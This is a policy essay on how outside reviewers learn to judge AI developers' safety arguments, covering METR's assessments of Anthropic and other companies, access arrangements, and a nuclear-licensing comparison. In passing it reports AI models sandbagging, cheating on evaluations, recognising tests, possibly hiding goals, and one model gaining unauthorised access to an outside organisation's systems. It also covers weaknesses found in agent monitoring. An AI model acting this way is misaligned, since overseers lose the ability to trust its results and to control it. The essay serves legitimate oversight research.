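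A developer can satisfy STREAM with a bad test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because the standard covers only how tests are reported. It was also written for benchmarks, although the paper includes preliminary guidance on trials with human participants. If the developer in the worked example followed the same principles, it would have to publish its group sizes, the uncertainty in its result and the largest effect it had decided in advance to treat as harmless. A competent reviewer could find the flaw from those figures.

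### Who keeps the skill

No systematic figures seem to exist on where evaluation researchers go after a grant ends, but a few individual moves are public. Luca Righetti worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI while co-writing STREAM, and is listed as a METR researcher on the Hong trial's paper. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector.

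All these people moved to, or between, organisations that might review a developer's work. But employers announce new staff more readily than departures, so we can't tell from these examples how many researchers have gone to AI companies, which can pay more. Researchers who join those companies can still do safety work, since developers need people who can design good trials and write honest arguments. But they can no longer serve as outside reviewers, and a government that paid for their training may have been counting on them to do so. Funders could find out how often this happens by asking grantees where they work two years later.

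The tests themselves may not stay useful that long. Three developers used versions of the virology test in their 2025 reports, which is a good return on roughly $0.4 million. But by early 2025, o3 already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, so a developer could no longer use the test to argue that such a model lacked expert knowledge. METR has the same problem with the software tasks it uses to track how long a job AI can complete. It expanded the set in January 2026, but within weeks the tasks were nearly too easy for the strongest models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

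Trials with people can also become unreliable. When METR was measuring how much AI speeds up software developers, some refused to take part or left out certain tasks because they expected AI to make that work faster, so the results probably understated the speedup. A researcher who has seen this happen will know to ask who dropped out of an AI developer's trial and why, even after the original study is obsolete.

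Laboratory trials may stay useful for longer. Most of the Hong trial's cost was fixed, and its organisers could add another model fairly easily. But four new frontier models came out while it was running, so its result was already out of date for the newest systems. METR's account suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release.

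### New methods or better judges

Assurance needs people who can judge a particular safety argument by a deadline, but research grants mostly reward other kinds of work. AISI's Challenge Fund looks for "novel, cutting-edge research projects". Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects that the AI Safety Fund announced in December 2025 involves reviewing a developer's safety argument. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A researcher can spend a year improving one test without ever having to decide that quickly whether someone else's imperfect test is good enough.

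The worked example supports this objection. Statisticians have had equivalence tests for decades, and the developer's mistake came from not using one. Funding a new method would not correct that mistake, but a short course for the developer's staff and their reviewers might.

Research could still help set the size of the next trial. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which required roughly 75 people per group, but only 6.6% of the people without AI succeeded. If the developer's stand-in task were equally hard, a trial would need more than 500 people per group, not 325, for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. At the Hong trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, that would cost around $13 million, though the actual cost should be lower because so much of it is fixed. A funder could also save money by testing four developers' models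 against one shared control group, which would take five groups of people instead of the eight needed for four separate trials.

For other claims, reviewers have no adequate method to apply, so hiring more of them would not solve the problem. AISI said in 2024 that every approach to measuring or reducing the risks from very capable models depended on unsolved scientific or engineering problems. One of these problems is the deliberate underperformance that worried DeepMind's reviewers. METR is studying how models might tamper with evaluations and whether very realistic simulations could stop them from noticing that they are being tested, but it doesn't know whether such simulations are feasible.

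Even without better methods, a skilled reviewer could tell a government that the evidence doesn't settle a developer's claim, which might be the most useful thing the government hears before a release. The lack of methods is therefore a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't justify neglecting reviewers. Whether methods or reviewers are scarcer depends on the claim. Assessing a developer's novice trial mainly takes a competent reviewer, while checking its claim that a model isn't hiding its abilities takes a better test.

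Some research trains judgement directly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 experienced forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the Hong trial before anyone knew it. Afterwards they compared the predictions with the result and looked at how people changed their views of the risk. A funder could ask reviewers to predict the result of each new trial, and would learn which of them tend to be right.

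### Paying for reviews

A funder who wants people to practise reviewing can pay them to do it. The DeepMind review took far less work than the Hong trial. But a review of one company's model is less useful to everyone else than a new test would be, so philanthropists and governments may expect the company to pay for it, which would make the reviewer dependent on the company whose work it is judging.

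SecureBio has published rules to limit this problem. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments, takes no money for others, and discloses which arrangement applied. Payment never depends on the results. A developer sees the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others.

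Under these rules, a reviewer of the 80-person trial could publish the objection that the groups were too small, but the developer could choose someone else next time. A reviewer who hopes for more work may therefore have a reason to be gentle, even if the payment doesn't depend on the result. A public body could deal with this by choosing the reviewer itself and paying from a common fund that all developers pay into.

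Pooling the money is not enough if companies keep control of how it is used. McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which selectively funded sympathetic scientists for decades. The Hong trial had much better protections. Its organisers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, and the funders had no authority over the design. But Hong and colleagues disclose that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Some results could have helped an attacker, so there was good reason to have a board. Still, the finding that AI hadn't significantly helped novices was welcome to AI companies, and outsiders can't know whether the board would have approved an alarming result as readily.

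Public money would remove the financial tie, but a reviewer who wants to test an unreleased model would still need its developer's permission.

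## Giving outside researchers access to models

Some developers let outside researchers study their models through structured access. The main argument for this is that it creates a pool of experts who work for neither the developers nor the state. They can study several companies' models, whereas a developer's staff mostly know their own. They can also publish findings that an official might have to keep secret, and they keep their jobs when an administration reorganises its testing agency. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

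Governments can draw on outside experts without passing a law on safety cases. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, works with UK AISI and belongs to a California task force on cybersecurity. Its president gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face hack in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses software METR built for running evaluations.

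### What each kind of access reveals

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | Claims an outsider can check | Use in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the released product responds | See whether the public model refuses the stand-in task |
| Reduced safeguards | Whether the model lacks an ability or only declines to use it | See whether it can guide a novice once it stops refusing |
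| Visible reasoning | Whether the model cheats or underperforms on purpose | Look for signs that it held back correct steps |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether a little training brings out an ability or removes a safeguard | See how much better the help could become |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | What happens inside the model, and whether results hold up without the developer's involvement | Look inside the model for knowledge missing from its answers |
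| Internal company information | How the developer trained, tested, used and monitored the model | Find out how many novices took part |

Poor access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A tester who gets past one safeguard may not know that a second, hidden one would have stopped a real attacker.

Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators detect deliberate underperformance, the problem that worried the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. But the reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR therefore also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers,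 which METR had to take on trust, made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

Testers can also check whether a model is failing on purpose by fine-tuning it on some correct solutions. A model that was failing on purpose will often improve quickly, while one that lacks the knowledge should improve less.

An outsider who has a model's weights can repeat any test without the developer watching, and the developer can't later withdraw access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights anyone could download.

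Even researchers with access to all of a company's model weights can't check some claims, such as how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

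### Proposals for wider access

Deep access does little for the public if the people who have it depend on the company or can't report what they find. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). A developer can provide some of these and withhold others, for instance by giving an independent evaluator full access but forbidding it to publish.

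OpenAI published guidance on third-party evaluations in May 2026. It covers how to design tests that reflect real use, measure whether safeguards work, make results reproducible and document them. Such advice could save new evaluators much trial and error. But evaluators may also need terms that a developer would not think to recommend, such as the right to publish criticism the developer dislikes.

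Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view that outside assessments can, "where appropriate", help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. That wording leaves companies a good deal of discretion. The EU's code of practice leaves them less, because it sets out situations in which developers need an independent assessment, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes. But the code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could both cite it in a dispute over fine-tuning access.

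Some researchers want regular audits and have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how thorough an audit is. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In a proposal on the risk of losing control of AI, METR asks for evidence on what incidents have happened inside a company, whether training might have hidden signs of something worse, whether AI agents could do serious harm there without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. All of this requires company information as well as access to a model.

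Uninvited researchers need legal protection more than they need on-site access. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher who tests whether a model helps with a dangerous task may look like an attacker. Supporters of a "safe harbour" want developers to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and handle dangerous results carefully. A legislature could write similar protection into law.

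A promise by developers not to sue researchers would be an easy way to enlarge the pool, because many academics could practise without any company having to select them. But it would mostly protect people using the public product, and would not commit a developer to showing researchers the size of a trial.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR much deeper access for an assessment of the AI agents each company used internally, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes the terms. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models at the time and read their raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was being made.

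METR assessed whole companies because a model can do damage inside a company before it is released, or even if it never is. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. It also used the companies' private incident reports, details of how the models were built, and statements that developers had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Separately, a METR researcher had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have begun operating on a small scale without human permission, but could not have kept going against a determined effort to stop them.

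METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The four companies had no right to approve that report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies such a right. METR sent them a draft as a notice a week before publication and made minor changes in response.

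The companies could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that nothing important was missing apart from the exceptions marked in the report. Each company could also leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of any of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company left because it disliked its private report.

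METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out comparisons between companies is a greater loss than leaving out weak claims, which a careful reviewer might omit anyway. METR's staff saw how four companies handle the same problem, which is one of the best ways to learn what good practice looks like. Officials who had only the public report learned much less about which company to question first. A regulator with a mandate would not have to worry about whether the companies would invite it back.

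Even so, METR assessed risk across several competing companies, though no law required them to take part. METR thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment covered one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was accelerating research there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six person-months, roughly 50% more than the DeepMind review. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

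The data included benchmark scores for internal models, computing used at different stages of training, and the company's forecasts for a future model, according to METR, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, writing as thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

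METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but including other developers' models lowered this to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

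Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Internal data on how unreleased models scored made that argument hard to defend.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

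That is a serious reason, since anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material had to be withheld for safety. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

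In the spring, METR said its public report left out almost nothing important. By the autumn, it had access to more information but could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Its staff probably learned more at Anthropic than in the four-company assessment, but researchers elsewhere had less to learn from.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who can explain what a company's records mean. In early October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both helped write early safety case sketches.

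OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not give details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He says that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained further. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI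 dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. OpenAI could sincerely want METR's scrutiny and still have rules about what its staff may pass on, and someone could break those rules with good intentions. OpenAI has not stopped working with outsiders altogether. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee, though they may have done the work before the dismissals.

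The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissals will discourage open disagreement over safety. It could also discourage employees from helping evaluators. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR might end their careers have good reason to answer only what they are asked, and outsiders often don't know what to ask. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules about what they may tell evaluators and someone to consult when they are unsure. An access agreement's terms on models or documents would not address this problem.

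### How large and independent the pool is

Few organisations get access this deep. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has given METR and Redwood Research internal access. More groups test models without internal access. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing".

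METR is therefore a large part of the pool. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, around seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the money may have to last several years. Its website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership. Six METR employees are working at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so one placement may occupy about a fifth of that staff. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a passage in METR's voice that calls independent groups "woefully under-resourced" for everything that companies and governments ask of them.

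To stay independent, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses. It is also not entirely separate from the state, since UK AISI is among its funders and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Many other assessors are smaller and more exposed to financial pressure, according to Tech Policy Press.

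New organisations would find it hard to join, because a company that shares an unreleased model needs to know that the model won't leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they refer to it by a code name. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A university group with three people and a shared server could hardly offer the same protection. As at CAISI, the secrecy also makes it harder for recruits to learn from their colleagues' work.

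The companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic says it looks for expertise in testing frontier models, including the ways such tests go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, though the company could presumably decline to have METR back. A commenter on METR's newsletter said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

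This may be changing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and few organisations can do that work. A company that quarrelled with METR would have to explain its choice of replacement. METR's staff don't seem intimidated, either. After the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

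Some outside researchers have clearly learned to judge developers' claims through access to their models. So far there are a few dozen of them in a handful of organisations, and most can do this work only while developers keep inviting them.

### The 80-person trial from inside the company

Suppose the developer in the worked example gives an outside evaluator internal access. The evaluator asks for the trial's records and learns within minutes that each group had 40 people and that nobody had decided in advance how large an effect would still count as harmless. Without those records, an evaluator with the weights could test the model's knowledge but would have to run a new trial to measure how much it helps novices. A trial with 325 people per group would cost about $8 million at the Hong trial's average cost per participant.

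Suppose the records show that the model refused to help 20 of the 40 novices who used it, that one of those 20 succeeded anyway, and that five of the 20 it did help succeeded. The success rate among those who got help is 25%, compared with 10% in the group without the model. This doesn't prove that the model helps. The novices who got answers may have asked better questions because they were more capable to begin with, and with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 9% to 49%. But the developer claimed that its model lacks the ability to help, and these records suggest that refusals may be much of the reason the novices with the model didn't do better. The developer would need to base its argument on its safeguards and show that they hold up against people trying to get past them.

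The evaluator writes this up, and the developer redacts the group sizes and the number of refusals, saying they reveal too much about the task. Under the terms METR had at Anthropic, the evaluator could still publish its conclusion that the trial was too small and say that the conclusion rests on redacted evidence. Readers would learn more than they would from a transparency report, but they would have to trust the evaluator's arithmetic. Under the terms of the four-company assessment, the developer could withdraw before approving anything, and the public might never hear that an evaluator had looked at the trial.

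## Whether review without legal consequences builds skill

An outside evaluator may find that a developer's trial was too small, but the developer can release the model anyway. Some people doubt that anyone can learn to judge safety arguments when developers are free to ignore the judgement. A regulator who refuses a licence has to give reasons, and the developer can appeal, so the developer's lawyers and engineers will look for every mistake in the regulator's argument. If an outside evaluator makes the same kind of mistake, the developer can ignore the evaluation, and the evaluator may never find out about the mistake.

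Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is writing about oversight, but authority also affects learning, because a supervisor who can insist on an answer can find out whether a suspicion was right.

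The opposing view is that people learn more from a review when less depends on the outcome. Developers can be more candid, as Anthropic was in its pilot report, and METR's staff can raise an objection they are unsure about, hear why it is wrong and drop it.

### When people can learn to judge

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when people can acquire it. The work must contain regular patterns, so that what an expert notices reliably predicts what happens later, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often have both, while stock pickers do not.

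Neither condition requires a legally binding decision, and such a decision can even reduce feedback. A regulator can learn that a model it approved was dangerous, but if it blocks a harmless model, it never sees what the model would have done and so can't learn of its mistake.

Reviewers of AI risk get very little feedback on their most important judgement, which is how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a reviewer has approved 20 models, believing that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. If the reviewer is right, there is about a 98% chance that none of the 20 will. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 82%. A clean record is therefore only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. It would take about 250 models without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by ten to one, or more than ten years of releases if six developers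 each release four major models a year.

Smaller incidents are more common, but people can take a long time to notice them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found this only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In March, METR had written that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident shows that the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look, although it does not contradict METR's statement because it happened in testing. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four it had already identified.

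The patterns are not very regular either. Each new model may behave differently from the last, and training may have taught it to do well on the tests that reviewers rely on. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She also writes that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and worries that talk of "auditing" them is premature.

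Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but much of a reviewer's work is explicit reasoning, so their findings are less discouraging for reviewers than they sound. Someone can learn from a textbook why 40 people per group is too few and check the arithmetic the same day. Reviewers can also learn quickly whether a developer has an answer to an objection. It is much harder for them to learn whether an objection they couldn't resolve was serious enough to stop a release.

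### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times without any legal power over the company, so its reviews are the best available evidence on what people learn from reviews without legal force. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's staff read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4, an internal review of it, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to place the model below one of its danger thresholds. They were also allowed to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

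METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. Anthropic first replied that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no power over Anthropic, but its request led Anthropic's staff to discover that they had been mistaken about how they trained the model.

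METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but had three significant objections to the final version. Opus 4 might be able to hide bad goals without reasoning about them in words. It might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

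METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one, who did not substantially contradict the company. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Opus 4.6 and went to Anthropic for publication checks in March 2026. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and a draft internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

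METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour. Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR already knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. For example, METR found 19 attempts in its own measurements in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ended up saying that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

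Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped eight objections. One was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR had pointed out that such goals might also arise earlier in training.

In May, METR published its review of the short section about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. By then, METR had received the questions from Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, details of the company's follow-up, and some of its internal evidence on whether AI was speeding up its research. The survey was worse than it had looked. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The survey's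 title and opening line also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. Anthropic followed up with five people whose first answers were less reassuring. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, since research could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that, with only this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still accepted that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey, which removed one significant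 objection and one minor one.

METR called an objection "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim without affecting the overall conclusion. The table counts the objections in METR's reviews before and after Anthropic's revisions. The post-revision figures for May assume the correction METR expected.

| Review | Subject | Significant objections | Minor objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
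| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

### Why the verdicts became harsher

Comparing early drafts is fairer, and significant objections rose from six for the report reviewed in October to eight for the one reviewed in March. The main published reviews show a rise from three to eight, but the October review covered a report that Anthropic had already revised for two months, while the March review covered the version METR first received. May's five objections are more striking because they concern a section only five pages long.

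METR's reviewers may have been getting better. The most useful evidence is Anthropic's staff survey, because METR examined it twice. In March, METR's specific complaint about how Anthropic reported the survey was that some employees had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them, and it rated this as minor. By May, METR had found several more faults, two of them significant enough to undermine the survey. But by then it also had the survey questions. And the survey had been one piece of evidence among many in the sabotage report, but was the main evidence in the later section on automated research, so any competent reviewer would have spent longer on it the second time.

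Some of METR's skill clearly came from research rather than from reviews. It doubted that employees could accurately judge what AI can do for them because it had run randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity. A regulator whose staff had only read safety cases might have accepted the survey more readily.

A weaker document probably explains most of the change. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic could still point to long tasks on which Opus 4 made obvious errors. By February 2026, most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show what its models couldn't do, so it asked its staff instead. A reviewer only as skilled as METR's were in October would have noticed the difference.

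The subject of the review had also changed. METR has spent years measuring how much work AI can do on its own, so it was unusually well placed to judge a claim about automated research. The reviewers may not have been the same people each time, either. An organisation can improve its reviews by hiring better reviewers, which helps the organisation but doesn't show that anyone learned from reviewing.

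### What Anthropic did with the advice

The reviews also provide some evidence about the developer's learning, because METR made recommendations and later saw whether Anthropic had followed them. In October 2025 METR recommended developing tests that could establish an upper limit on what more capable models can do. Four months later Anthropic was relying on the staff survey instead, and the lack of such a limit became one of METR's two main objections. METR still thought the tests were feasible. In October it had also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents. The unauthorised access by Opus 4.6 happened three months after that recommendation and went unnoticed for seven months.

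Supporters of binding review can fairly say that a regulator would have made the tests a condition of release. Anthropic might still have struggled to produce them in time, but it would have had a much stronger reason to try.

Other advice had more effect. METR had urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and by the end of the first review it was encouraged by the steps Anthropic proposed for future models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, a limitation METR had raised in both sabotage reviews. Disclosing this limitation helps later readers, though it is easier than fixing the problem.

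The exchanges also show some of the candour that low stakes are meant to allow. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks. Anthropic's staff had looked at the tasks themselves, which substantially reassured METR about the failed check.

### Agreeing is different from deciding

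METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk in all three reviews, and its reviews of the August report were consistent with this. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

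In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models Anthropic had in July might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement was more serious than a complaint about a survey, and it came after METR had received far more internal information but no additional legal power.

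METR may have agreed each time because Anthropic was right each time. Nobody can yet tell whether METR would recognise a case in which the company was wrong, or say so under pressure. The May review shows why this is difficult to learn from voluntary work. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, so METR could accept a conclusion that Anthropic had failed to support. An official deciding whether to allow the release would not have had evidence from those months. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the faults critical if Anthropic couldn't provide it.

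The official would have had to choose between delaying a model that was probably safe and approving a poor argument. METR's reviewers have practised finding faults in such arguments, but they have not practised making that choice.

### Optional reviews of reactor designs

Nuclear regulators have more experience with non-binding reviews. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission offers a vendor design review, in which it examines a reactor design before anyone applies to build it. The review is voluntary, and the company pays for it. In the first phase, the commission's staff check whether the company understands Canadian requirements and intends to meet them. In the second, they look for fundamental barriers to licensing, and in the third, the company can follow up on particular topics. The review does not result in a licence or certificate, and the commission can still refuse a later application.

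The BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE Hitachi, is the most encouraging example. The commission's staff completed the first two phases of their review in March 2023. They found no fundamental barriers but identified parts of the design that needed more work. Ontario Power Generation had applied in October 2022 to build one at its Darlington site, and the commission granted a construction licence in April 2025. Staff assessing the application could draw on what their organisation had already learned about the design.

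This is consistent with the early review having helped, but one licence isn't enough to show that it did. The BWRX-300 is based on a larger reactor that US regulators had already certified, so its licensing might have gone fairly smoothly anyway. The Enhanced CANDU 6 had completed all three phases of the early review by 2013, but nobody has built one. The staff who reviewed it presumably learned something, but they never found out whether a full licensing review would have uncovered problems they had missed. Measuring the benefit would require comparing how long licensing took and how many late changes regulators demanded for similar designs with and without an early review, and Canada has licensed too few new designs for that.

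Canada's reviewers give advice that has no legal force, but they work from detailed requirements that a reactor must eventually meet, and they know that colleagues may go over the same ground if an application follows. METR has had to devise its own categories for rating how serious a fault is, which weakens the comparison as support for voluntary AI review. A government could copy the more useful part of the Canadian arrangement by publishing the standard it expects to apply to AI models later and inviting developers to submit a safety argument for unofficial review against it.

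### What transferable skill would look like

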